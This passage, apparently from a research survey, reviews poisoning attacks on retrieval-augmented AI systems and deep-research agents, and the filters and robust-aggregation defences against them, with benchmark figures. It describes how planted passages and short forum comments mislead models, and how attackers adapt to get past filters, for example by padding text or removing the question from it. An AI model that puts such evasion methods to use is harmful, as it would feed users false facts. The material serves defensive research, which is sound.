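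| Accuracy under attack, ML-FilterRAG | 90.5% | 84.9% | 81.0% |

Even without planted texts, GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer to 9%, 5% and 2% of the questions, so the filters removed nearly all of the attack's effect.

The results depend on choosing the threshold ε well. On MS MARCO, lowering ε to 0.1 reduced attack success to 5%, but accuracy fell to 62.4% because the filter also discarded clean passages. Raising it to 0.3 let more planted texts through, and attack success rose to 20%. An operator on the open web has no labelled attacks for finding the best value, which may differ between long articles and two-line snippets.

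The test was also easier than a live search. Edemacu and colleagues gave the filter two planted and two clean passages for each question, and the main model then read two. A filter that recognised both planted passages therefore left exactly two clean ones for the model to read. When nearly all the retrieved passages are planted, as in PoisonedRAG's own tests on Natural Questions, even a perfect filter leaves the model with almost nothing to read. Running the small model on every candidate also takes more computation.

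Edemacu and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG's texts, whose writers did not know about the filter. An attacker who knows about Freq-Density could lower it by adding unrelated words. With 40 new words that match nothing, the forum comment would score 9/49, or about 0.18, and pass. The extra words might also lower its search rank, so the attacker would have to balance passing the filter against ranking well. The filter could score each sentence separately to counter this, but it would then discard even more short, direct answers from legitimate pages.

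Swapping in synonyms should work less well, because the filter normally counts looser matches too. When Edemacu and colleagues made it count only exact matches, planted texts made up 41.5% of what the main model read, compared with 6.5% at the usual setting.

### Passage detectors from 2026

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, look at how passages group together. Several planted texts for one question tend to be more alike than honest passages are. Their filter retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates, and sorts the rest into groups by the distance between their embeddings. Each group gets the score

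suspicion = r · log(n + 1) · 1/(σ + ε)

where r is the group's similarity to the question, n is its size, σ is the average distance of its members from its centre, and ε here is only a small constant that prevents division by zero. The filter removes the highest-scoring group with at least three members.

With the defence and five planted texts per question, attacks on six models, including GPT-5, succeeded on average 4.0% of the time on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS MARCO. Without a defence, they succeeded 23% to 40% of the time against GPT-4o and 77% to 87% against Llama-2-13B.

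Jiao and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the filter, which too few studies do. One attacker wrote 15 texts per question and used feedback from the filter to choose the five that were least alike. This raised the attack's success rate to 23%, still far below the 77% without a defence.

A more serious weakness is that the filter can remove honest passages because they agree with each other. When Jiao and colleagues added reworded versions of correct passages, with no attack, the filter removed 35.6% of the honest passages and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. In the traveller's case, the filter would miss the two planted passages because they are too few to count as a group. If a third honest page also gave 0142, the filter might remove all three honest pages.

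Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, measure each passage's effect on the answer. The system writes an answer from all the passages and then one more with each passage left out in turn. Passage i gets the score

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + λ · [ΔHᵢ]₊

where sᵢ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage i, ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed, and λ is 0.5. In the main experiments, the system drops the passage with the highest score. With five passages, the model runs six times instead of once.

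This filter reduced attack success to zero in every completed test on Natural Questions, but the attack was already weak. In one setting, a retriever trained to rank planted texts lower had already cut success to 7.2%. Kumar and colleagues wrote the planted texts themselves, acknowledge that real attacks may be stronger, and have not yet tested the filter on PoisonedRAG. The design also has trouble when sources agree. If the forum comment and the directory listing both give 0199, removing one may leave the answer unchanged. But a clinic's own page may be the only source for its opening hours, so removing it would change the answer completely.

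Mohanty and colleagues show that a defence can appear effective until the attacker adapts. Their system screens documents as they enter the archive, reranks the retrieved passages by trust, and compares answers from three language models. It cut attack success on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. Then they removed the exact question from the start of each planted text and added a plausible title. All 500 texts passed the entry screen, and attack success was 62%, compared with 56% for a system with no defence. These edits left the false claim unchanged and required no access to the retriever.

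Some detectors examine the model's internals instead. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* describes filters that drop passages that receive abnormal attention from the model. Only an operator with access to those internals can use these filters, and *Cordon-MAS* (2026) argues that they too are fragile when attackers optimise their texts to avoid detection. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) says that the defences it reviews weigh sources against one another but don't check values against an authoritative record.

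### Whose pages an AI system may use

All of these filters can remove honest text, and some publishers will probably lose more than others. A large newspaper has a long track record and staff who notice when its traffic falls, but the owner of a small clinic's website may never find out that AI systems have stopped using it.

The published tests don't show how often the filters would discard legitimate pages in minority languages such as Welsh or Yoruba. Edemacu, Jiao and their colleagues all used English question sets, and GuardRAG compares passages with an encoder built for English. A perplexity filter might reject good writing in a minority language simply because its model was trained on little text in that language.

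On disputed political topics, the filter's designer has to decide what counts as suspicious. GuardRAG's rule could remove several newspapers' reports of the same event even if they are worded differently, while a rule against outliers would remove dissenting views. Anyone rating credibility has to judge which claims are false, and American conservatives have accused NewsGuard of political bias, which it denies. Rules against conduct such as copying pages in bulk or impersonating a company are easier to defend because a reviewer can apply them without taking a side in the dispute.

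Google's site reputation policy led to such a dispute. The policy targets outside content that a trusted site hosts mainly to exploit the site's ranking, such as a casino advertisement on a medical site. Reuters' *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026) reports that publishers complained. According to Outlook Business, the European Commission was concerned that Google could demote news publishers for carrying content from commercial partners.

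Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) says that since 30 August, manual penalties under the policy no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area. Google may instead rank the disputed section separately from the rest of the site. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* notes that the change covers manual demotions but not automated ranking, which largely determines where pages appear. *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, describes the change as a cost of European competition law because the policy was one of several measures to improve search results.

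Ranking already makes these choices, as defenders of filtering can point out. A retriever that passes on five passages leaves out almost everything on the web, and a system with no filter would still favour some publishers. But a reader of ordinary search results can scroll down to the page that ranks eleventh. A page discarded before an AI answer is written usually leaves no trace, so neither the reader nor the publisher knows to object.

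To show people what filtering removes, an operator could publish its rules, report how many sites and passages it excludes by language and subject, and tell readers when it has left out a highly ranked source. Publishing exact thresholds would be unwise, because an attacker could use them to adjust a text to get past the filter. Google already takes roughly this approach, publishing its rules but keeping its detection methods private.

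An appeal lets a publisher correct a mistake. Google notifies site owners of manual actions through its Search Console service and lets them request reconsideration. In the European Economic Area, it also promises quick answers with more detailed reasons, and eligible sites can take a dispute to mediation. These rights do little for an owner who hasn't registered for notices, and they don't suit a passage filter that discards thousands of texts an hour. The operator of such a filter could log the discarded passages and have people review a sample. If 1% of those passages were in Welsh, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten of them, so the reviewers would need to sample each language separately.

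Readers can also have some say in which sources are used. In May 2026 Google began extending its "preferred sources" feature, which lets people choose sites they want to see, to AI Overviews and AI Mode. An operator can also limit the damage by matching the filter to the question. For example, it could exclude forum comments when someone asks for an airline's phone number but use them when someone asks which seats are uncomfortable.

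## Combining passages so that a few poisoned ones cannot decide the answer

Any filter lets some planted passages through, and if they enter the prompt beside the genuine ones, a single persuasive passage may decide the whole answer. Another family of defences limits the damage by having the model read each passage separately and then combining the partial answers. The forum comment can still produce a partial answer of "0199", but it can't make the model disregard the airline's contact page, because the model never reads the two together.

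### How RobustRAG combines the answers

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built RobustRAG, which later defences of this kind usually take as the system to beat. Its keyword version works in five steps:

1. The retriever returns k passages, ten by default.
2. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or replies "I don't know" if the passage contains nothing relevant.
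3. The system sets aside the "I don't know" replies and extracts keywords from the remaining n answers. It counts a keyword once per answer, so a passage that repeats 0199 twenty times adds only one to the count.
4. It drops every keyword whose count is below a threshold μ = min(α·n, β). For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3.
5. The model answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without seeing any passage.

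Counting keywords works better than counting whole answers, because "0142" and "call the desk on the number ending in 0142" are the same answer in different words.

The other version combines the answers while the model writes. For each new word, the model makes a separate prediction from each passage, and the system adds up the probabilities. A probability can't exceed 1, so k′ planted passages can add at most k′ to any word's total. If the honest passages give "0142" a total of 6.5 and every other word less than 0.5, two planted passages can't raise any other word to 2.5. When the gap between the two leading words is no larger than a set margin η, the system uses the word the model would have chosen without any passages. This version suits longer answers, which lose too much when reduced to keywords, but it needs access to the model's probabilities.

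### Two planted passages, then five

Suppose a search for the airline's number returns ten passages, and the operator has set the threshold at three. One passage has no information about the number.

| | Passages giving 0142 | Planted passages giving 0199 | Numbers that survive | Winner of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two planted | 7 | 2 | 0142 | 0142 |
| Five planted | 4 | 5 | 0142 and 0199 | 0199 |

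With two planted passages, only 0142 reaches the final prompt. With five, both numbers do, and the model has to choose between them without seeing the passages or the counts. A majority vote would choose the fraudster's number, 0199. Raising the threshold to five would make things worse, because only 0199 would meet it.

A threshold of three is also stricter than the default. Nine passages gave an answer, so the default would be min(0.2 × 9, 3) = 1.8, and two planted passages would have been enough for 0199 to survive. With ten passages, the default threshold never exceeds two. A higher threshold stops more planted claims but also removes correct details that only one or two honest pages mention, such as the service desk's opening hours.

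### What the certificate guarantees

RobustRAG comes with a certificate, which is a proven lower limit τ on the quality of its answer to a given question when an attacker adds up to k′ passages. The limit holds whatever those passages contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows every detail of the system. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, τ = 1 means that the system answers correctly under every such attack.

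Nobody can test every possible text, but the threshold leaves only a limited number of outcomes to test. The k′ planted passages push the lowest-ranked k′ honest ones out of the top k, so the calculation starts from the honest passages that remain. With a fixed threshold of three and two planted passages, there are three cases:

- A keyword in three or more honest answers always survives, because adding passages can't lower its count.
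- A keyword in no honest answer never survives, because two planted passages can raise its count only to two.
- A keyword in one or two honest answers survives if the attacker repeats it often enough.

The program tries every combination of the keywords that the attacker can control, gets the model's answer to each, and records the worst score. The attacker can exploit these keywords if one honest page still lists an old number, because two planted passages can repeat that number and bring its count to three. The attacker can't introduce a new number this way, but can bring back an obsolete one.

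The condition is simpler for a plain vote between fixed options, where the winner must lead the runner-up by more than k′ votes among the remaining honest passages.

The certificate assumes that at most k′ of the retrieved passages are planted, and that the model always picks its most probable next word, so that the same input gives the same output. Calculating it also requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be honest. Researchers have these for a test set, but an operator has neither for the traveller's question, and so can't attach a certificate to the live answer.

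### Accuracy and added cost

Xiang and colleagues sampled 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from RealtimeQA, a dataset of questions about recent events, and retrieved the passages with Google Search. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B with ten passages per question. In the attack tests, one of the ten was a PoisonedRAG text.

| | No defence | Keywords | Next-word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
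| RealtimeQA, no attack | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RealtimeQA, under attack | 9% | 64% | 60% |
| RealtimeQA, certified | none | 34% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, no attack | 57% | 56% | 53% |
| Natural Questions, under attack | 33% | 55% | 51% |
| Natural Questions, certified | none | 31% | 36% |

The keyword version kept its 64% accuracy on RealtimeQA under this attack, but its certified accuracy was only 34%. This means that a stronger attack on the same questions, even one that nobody has devised yet, could reduce accuracy further, but not below 34%. Certified accuracy falls as the number of planted passages rises, and reaches zero when five of the ten are planted.

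The defence lowers the quality of longer answers more. When Mistral-7B wrote short biographies, a language-model judge gave them 78.4 out of 100 without the defence, 64.8 with its keyword version, and 71.2 with the better of two settings for its next-word version.

RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an undefended system in these tests. It needs a model call for each passage, but each call reads only that passage. The paper on TrustRAG, a rival system, reports a slowdown of 11 to 12 times for RobustRAG. One possible reason is that its tests ran the calls one after another instead of together.

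### TrustRAG and the model's own knowledge

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is meant to work even when planted passages outnumber honest ones. It first sorts the passages into two clusters by their embeddings and looks for a suspiciously tight cluster, much as GuardRAG does. A single planted passage has no other planted passages to cluster with, so it usually ends up among honest ones. TrustRAG therefore also measures how many words the passages in a cluster share. If they share few, it keeps the whole cluster and leaves any planted passage for the next stage to handle.

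In this method, the model writes down what it already knows about the question. It compares this with the remaining passages, groups those that agree, and discards irrelevant or conflicting material. Finally, it decides whether to answer from its own knowledge or the retrieved information.

The table shows the two defences on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B and five retrieved passages.

| Planted passages | RobustRAG: correct | RobustRAG: attacker's answer | TrustRAG: correct | TrustRAG: attacker's answer |
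|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | – | 82% | – |
| 1 of 5 | 51% | 27% | 82% | 9% |
| 2 of 5 | 37% | 46% | 83% | 1% |
| 3 of 5 | 23% | 63% | 84% | 1% |
| 5 of 5 | 11% | 83% | 83% | 2% |

TrustRAG answered 83% of the questions correctly even when all five passages were planted, so nearly all of those correct answers must have come from the model's memory. The same model answered 70% correctly with no passages at all, and writing down what it knew first may have helped with some of the others. The clustering stage did little against a single planted passage. With clustering alone, the attack still succeeded half the time, and adding the comparison with memory reduced this to 9%.

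These results depend on the questions being about settled facts that the model learned in training. On RealtimeQA, the two models that Xiang and colleagues tested answered only 8% and 2% of questions correctly without retrieval. Those models are old and small, but a newer model won't have learned about changes made after its training either. Suppose the airline replaced a number ending in 0177 with 0142 last month, and the model learned 0177 in training. The old number contradicts both the contact page and the forum comment, so it gives no reason to prefer the honest page. If the model answers with the old number, the traveller gets a dead line, or reaches a fraudster who has since acquired the number.

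TrustRAG makes three model calls per question and took about twice as long as an undefended system.

### Giving higher-ranked passages more influence

RobustRAG treats the first search result and the tenth alike. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included three of RobustRAG's developers, uses the ranking as evidence of reliability. The model again answers from each passage separately, and the system removes passages that produce "I don't know". A small classifier then tests every pair of answers for contradiction, and the system keeps the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked passages. The model then writes the final answer from the full text of the chosen passages together, not just from a list of keywords.

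In the ten-passage example, this method keeps the seven honest passages when two are planted, but it keeps the planted passages when there are five of them. Rank matters only in a tie. The traveller's original search produced a tie, with two passages for each number, so the method would keep the pair containing the highest-ranked passage. If the classifier didn't treat the two numbers as contradictory, both would reach the final prompt.

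The guarantee covers attacks on up to a fifth of the passages. Within that limit, the chance of choosing any planted passage shrinks rapidly as more passages are retrieved, provided the contradiction test makes few enough errors. With eight honest passages, for example, the proof requires the test to wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than about 6% of the time. The proof holds only when there are enough passages, so it gives no exact figure for ten. With a perfect contradiction test, the method would work whenever fewer than half of the passages were planted.

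Shen and colleagues injected an instruction into one of ten passages, and reported similar trends for false claims. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Natural Questions.

| | No attack | Top-ranked passage attacked | Tenth passage attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

For larger searches, the system samples passages instead of comparing them all. It retrieves 50, draws 20 pairs at random, and gets an answer from each pair. Each passage is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it. The top passage has about a 10% chance of being picked in each draw, while the fiftieth has about a 2% chance of being picked at all across the 40 draws. On RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B scored 72% both with no attack and when the attacker controlled the fiftieth passage,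 but 54% when the attacker controlled the first.

Weighting passages by search rank therefore helps when fraudulent pages rank low, but can hurt when they rank high. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent more than two decades making high positions hard to reach. This argument is reasonable for searches for an airline's name, but less so when a fraudster has written a page to match a narrow question or posted on a university's site.

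Newer methods also claim formal guarantees, among them *PRA-RAG* (2026) and *RAGSentinel* (2026), which uses RobustRAG and TrustRAG as baselines.

### What independent tests found

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks against seven defences. The table shows some of their results on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini and five passages. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, then the attack success rate.

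| Attack | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 27% / 62% | 43% / 31% | 68% / 5% |
| CorruptRAG, one of its two versions | 4% / 88% | 46% / 26% | 70% / 4% |
| Instruction to refuse the question | 15% / 85% | 42% / 53% | 75% / 1% |

TrustRAG kept its advantage in this independent test, although the questions again favoured a model that can answer from memory. RobustRAG's certificate did not cover the test conditions, because planted texts seem to have filled nearly all of the five places. RobustRAG still halved PoisonedRAG's success rate, but it answered correctly less than half the time.

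Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, retested adapted versions of both defences, which may behave differently from the originals. They compared answers to the same questions with and without each defence to count the attacks it stopped and the false answers it introduced. With one planted passage among five on HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 outputs and added it to 20 others, so the total stayed at 60 out of 100. RobustRAG's keyword method removed it from 15 and added it to 15 others.

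These counts only record whether the attacker's answer appears in the output. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 outputs that TrustRAG had changed, they confirmed 16 of the 20 removals of the attacker's answer but only 6 of the 20 additions. The other 14 mentioned the false claim to question or reject it. A language model used to judge endorsement found that 35 of the undefended answers endorsed the false claim, compared with 11 of TrustRAG's. On Natural Questions, the keyword method looks slightly better than TrustRAG when mentions are counted (42 against 46), but the judge found endorsement in 20 of the keyword method's answers and only 7 of TrustRAG's.

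The judge's verdicts do not establish how TrustRAG affects answers when there is no attack. On 200 unattacked questions from each dataset, the judge gave no clear verdict on whether TrustRAG's answer was correct for 147 on HotpotQA and 139 on Natural Questions, compared with 80 and 66 for the undefended system. TrustRAG may be giving vaguer answers, which would make it less useful than its developers' accuracy figures suggest.

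Dahal and Xiong also tried telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one planted passage, this instruction raised endorsement of the attacker's answer from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions.

### When honest passages are not the majority

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a robust answer requires more useful honest passages than planted ones, because otherwise even a person couldn't reach the right answer from the passages alone. Honest passages that don't answer the question aren't counted, so three honest passages out of five may supply only one correct answer. In the TrustRAG experiments, RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer to 46% of questions when only two of the five passages were planted.

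Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that, for most of the original Natural Questions in their benchmark, only one of the top five passages contained the correct answer. When they added correct texts to the collection at two scales, with no other defence, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% and then to 3%, while that of the CorruptRAG version in the table fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. Accurate pages therefore protect against poisoning, but a topic with few pages lacks that protection. Suppose a search about a small clinic returns one accurate passage, one planted passage and eight that don't answer the question. RobustRAG's default threshold is then min(0.2 × 2, 3) = 0.4, so both answers survive. A threshold of three removes both, leaving the model with only what it learned in training. If the attacker adds a second page, a majority vote gives the false answer.

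Fraudsters who post in bulk can plant a majority of the passages even on a busy topic. If each of nine passages that answer a question had an independent 20% chance of being planted, the chance of five or more planted ones would be about 2%, rising to about 27% if each had a 40% chance. But the posts are not independent, because a fraudster writes them all for the same question, and if one ranks well the others probably will too. Giving each website a single vote would stop a fraudster who posts five comments on one forum, but not one who posts on five sites.

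Detectors can depend on the same assumption. Dahal and Xiong tested one that looks for unusual gaps between the passages' retrieval scores. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, it caught 59 of the 60 outputs containing the attacker's answer, but with five it caught none of the 96 such outputs.

Questions that need facts from several pages are hard for these defences even without an attacker. Suppose a traveller asks what it costs to change a flight with the airline that bought a smaller carrier. One page names the buyer and another gives its fees. A model that reads the pages separately can't answer from either, and a keyword that appears in only one partial answer may fall below the threshold. Zhou and colleagues tested three models without an attack on HotpotQA, which has questions of this kind. RobustRAG answered 54% correctly with each model, while undefended systems scored 71% to 82%.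 Having the facts on separate pages probably explains only part of this loss, because with GPT-4o accuracy fell just as sharply on Natural Questions, from 76% to 45%. ReliabilityRAG lets the model read the chosen passages together at the end, but it may already have removed a page that couldn't answer the question alone.

Reading passages separately protects against planted text that works only in combination with an honest page, though this attack seems weak so far. Dahal and Xiong tried the attack on 311 HotpotQA questions with no defence in place. Llama-3-8B gave the attacker's answer 27 times, but only 7 of those cases needed both passages. A larger Llama model produced no such cases.

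An operator can have the model read passages in small groups, so that it can combine facts within each group. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests, groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. But ten passages make only four groups, and two planted passages in different groups can corrupt half of them. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking a complex question into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each. Each simpler question then needs its own majority of unpoisoned passages. If planted passages had a 5% chance of deciding the answer to each of two independent questions, the chance of at least one false fact in the final answer would be almost 10%.

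## One planted comment tested against three defences

Researchers have mostly tested each defence with their own attacks, questions and models, so published results rarely show whether filtering sources, passages or answers works best. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested all three against the same attack, a short comment added to a page that searches already return. The fraudster in the traveller's case used a similar method, posting in an existing forum.

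Their targets were deep-research agents, which break a question into parts, run many searches and write a long report with citations.

### Pages that keep coming back

An attacker who edits one page can't know what each user will type or which searches the agent will run. The attack can still work if the same page turns up for many questions on a topic. Zhang and colleagues call this recurrence. For an agent A, a page u and a set Q of related questions,

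ρ_A(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) · Σ_q 𝟏[ u ∈ R_A(q) ]

where the sum covers every question q in Q, and R_A(q) is the set of pages that the agent retrieves for q. An agent called OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, so the video's recurrence was 11/11, or 1. The measure doesn't show how high the page ranked or whether the agent used it.

The team tested three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, using Google search results and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The 176 questions covered 11 topics, including antivirus software, brunch in Detroit, cancelling Amazon Prime, and dating apps for divorced men over 50. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved URLs were on platforms where the public can post, and more than half of these were on Reddit. For each system, there were at least 10 topics in which the same user-generated page was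 retrieved for two or more questions.

The choice of questions explains part of this overlap. The 176 questions are 16 original questions, each with ten rewordings by a language model, so a page about cancelling Xfinity, an American internet service, is likely to turn up for several wordings of the same request. Recurrence also varied by topic. STORM found 48 recurring user-generated pages about cancelling Xfinity and one about weight-loss supplements.

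The paper argues that the attacker doesn't need to know how the user will phrase the question. The experiment only partly tests this, because the researchers chose the target pages from searches the agents had run for these same questions. They also tuned the planted text to 80% of the questions in each topic. A stricter test would use some of the original questions to choose the page and write the comment, then measure the attack on others.

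### A comment that never reached the web

The researchers considered it unethical to publish false recommendations, so they built a program, GeoStorm, that sits between the agent and its search tool. GeoStorm adds the planted text to the end of the material from the target page, but only when a search returns that page. The attack therefore depends on real search results, but no real user sees the comment.

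GPT-4o-mini wrote an advertisement for a fictional product, rewrote it with generative engine optimization (GEO) techniques, and cut it to about 13 words. One comment, planted in a Reddit thread, promoted an invented restaurant in Austin called Sol Azteca. Co-STORM then described Sol Azteca as highly recommended, listed it with real restaurants, and cited the thread.

In the main test, the agents read only search-result snippets, usually about 25 words long, because Reddit blocks the simple requests that these systems use to fetch pages. The test added 13 words to a snippet, but in a real search those words would appear only if the search engine quoted the attacker's comment. A busy thread may have hundreds of comments, and the engine could easily quote another one.

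A second test avoids this assumption. The researchers took full Reddit threads from an archive, typically about 1,000 words long, and added about 130 words of promotion at the end. This placement puts the attacker at a disadvantage because some agents cut off long text.

### Mentions among exposed runs and among all runs

For each run, the researchers recorded whether the planted text reached the agent (exposure), whether the report cited the edited page, and whether it mentioned the fictional product. No report mentioned the product without exposure. The share of all runs that mention it is therefore the exposure rate times the share of exposed runs that mention it, as in the earlier formula for attack success. For STORM with one edited snippet, this is 0.762 × 0.486, or about 37%.

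| Edited text | Agent | Exposed runs | Exposed runs that mention the product | All runs that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One snippet | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| One snippet | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| One snippet | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Up to three snippets | Co-STORM | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Up to three snippets | STORM | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| Up to three snippets | OmniThink | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
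| Up to three full threads | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| Up to three full threads | STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| Up to three full threads | OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, reports cited the planted text 38–51% of the time. In the results table, that range is the share of exposed runs that mentioned the product, and the share among all runs was 22–37%. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, repeats the higher range as a citation rate for reports. Triedman gave a better summary in a July 2026 interview with Indicator, a publication about digital investigations, when he put the success rate at 20–40%.

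Even "all runs" may not include all 176 questions. The table gives no run counts, and its percentages don't fit 176 runs per agent. Co-STORM's one-snippet figures would fit 127 runs, 77 of them exposed, with 39 mentions in the exposed runs. If the researchers left out questions for which they had no recurring page to edit, Co-STORM's rate over all 176 questions would be about 22% instead of 31%.

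The measure also only looks for the product's name, so a report that warned readers about Sol Azteca would count as a success for the attacker. The published examples clearly endorse the product, but they don't show how many of the other mentions did.

The agents differed mainly in how they selected text. Co-STORM stores snippets as evidence without filtering them, and it cited the edited page in every exposed run. OmniThink keeps only the three pieces of text closest in meaning to each section of the report, so it often dropped the planted sentence.

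How often reports mentioned the planted product also depended on the subject. With one edited snippet, exposed reports about dating apps mentioned the fictional app 40% to 82% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 0% to 30% for the cryptocurrency. The researchers suggest that the model is more likely to treat an unknown coin as suspect than an unknown roadside assistance service, which fits easily into a discussion of such services. For the vacuum cleaners, Co-STORM and STORM mentioned the planted product in only 14% and 18% of exposed runs, perhaps because the user had asked about two named vacuum cleaners.

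These figures for single topics are unstable. In a separate test of comment length on the Xfinity topic, a 13-word comment got the product into 72% of Co-STORM's exposed reports. The main test found 41% with the same topic, one edited page and a comment of about the same length. A comment of about eight words worked in 15% of exposed runs, while one of about 21 words worked in all of them. The trend for Co-STORM is plausible, but the exact percentages come from small numbers of runs.

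### Longer pages and supplement questions

In the full-thread test, the planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything retrieved, and reports still mentioned the product in 30–53% of exposed runs. The paper compares these results with those for one edited snippet and finds little change for Co-STORM. Because the full-thread test edited up to three pages, three edited snippets are a fairer comparison. Against those, the rate among exposed runs fell by 9 to 12 percentage points for every agent, although the planted text was ten times as long. Longer pages therefore offer a little protection.

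The researchers later tried 460 questions about supplements, adapted from Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take something, such as a research peptide or a drug used without approval to slow ageing. A language model turned each post into one clear question and kept any medical conditions and doses the writer had mentioned. With one edited page, the agent's reports recommended a fake compound 10% of the time.

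The 10% rate is lower than in the main test, but each success matters more because a person with a medical condition might act on the answer. The questions also came from real posts, so they vary more than rewordings of a few originals, which makes the rate a better guide to what an attacker could expect on this subject. It applies only if the planted comment stays online and reaches the agent.

### Blocking sites where the public can post

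The bluntest defence removes user-generated pages before the agent reads them. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight platforms in Co-STORM: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Medium, Instagram, TikTok, Quora and Wikipedia. Blocking a platform keeps out any comment planted there, so the experiment measured only how much blocking harmed the reports. The team ran the 176 questions without an attack and compared the reports produced with and without blocking.

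| Average per question | All sources | Eight platforms blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Different pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

A small language model scored the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. According to the abstract, blocking degrades the reports, but the loss is only 0.04 points. The researchers' explanation is that the score mostly reflects how well a report is written and depends little on where the material came from. A fluent restaurant guide based on tourist sites could score as well as one based on local diners' comments.

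The average could also hide a loss on a few topics. Two of the 11 topics, Mexican food in Austin and brunch in Detroit, account for 22 of the 176 questions. If blocking lowered the scores for those questions by 0.32 points and changed no others, the average would fall by 0.04. Separate scores for each topic would show such a loss, and ratings from people who know the restaurants would be better still.

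The experiment doesn't establish that blocking is nearly harmless, but it also doesn't support the claim that blocking does serious damage. An operator could reasonably try blocking for many questions, such as requests for a company's telephone number.

The list of platforms is a weaker point because it omits the travel forum and the business directory where the traveller's false number appeared. The web has so many small forums, review pages and comment sections that a complete list would be hard to compile. The researchers also acknowledge that blocking wouldn't stop text planted on a compromised blog. Blocking all of Wikipedia is too drastic a way to keep out a few bad edits, many of which volunteers soon reverse.

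### Screening text by how predictable it is

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n words w₁ to wₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave each word after reading the earlier ones. A high value means that the words surprised the model. Perplexity filters reject high values, which works against attacks that optimise strings of odd characters. PoisonedRAG's fluent texts had already shown that this doesn't work well against ordinary prose.

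Zhang and colleagues compared 300 snippets that included planted text with 300 clean ones of similar length. They tried three scores:

- GPT-2 perplexity, using a small OpenAI model from 2019.
- Log-rank, which is based on how high each word stands in GPT-2's list of likely next words.
- Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text that compares the predictions of two versions of GPT-2.

Each result is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score will correctly order one randomly chosen planted snippet and one randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The three scores had AUROCs of 0.675, 0.615 and 0.650.

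These figures apply only if the filter treats low values as suspicious, because the planted snippets were more predictable than the clean ones. The usual filter, which rejects surprising text, would have an AUROC of only 0.325 with GPT-2 perplexity. It would tend to discard real comments and keep the advertisements.

Reversing the filter wouldn't help much. The average GPT-2 score was 3.29 for planted snippets and 3.51 for clean ones, with a lot of overlap. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a filter that rejected everything below 3.29 would catch half of the planted snippets and about 31% of the clean ones. Since planted comments are rare on the real web, nearly everything it rejected would be clean. An attacker could also write the comment by hand in the thread's untidy style.

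Each planted snippet also contained the page's original text, which pulls its score towards the average for clean snippets. A filter that scored each sentence separately might do better, although it would have very few words to judge.

### Asking a model to screen each page

A language model could read each retrieved text and look for promotion or other signs of manipulation. Screening only the user-generated pages would add 1.4 to 5.3 model calls per question, 7% to 11% more than the agents already make. Screening every page would add 33% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues call this defence prohibitively expensive, but their figures don't support such a strong term.

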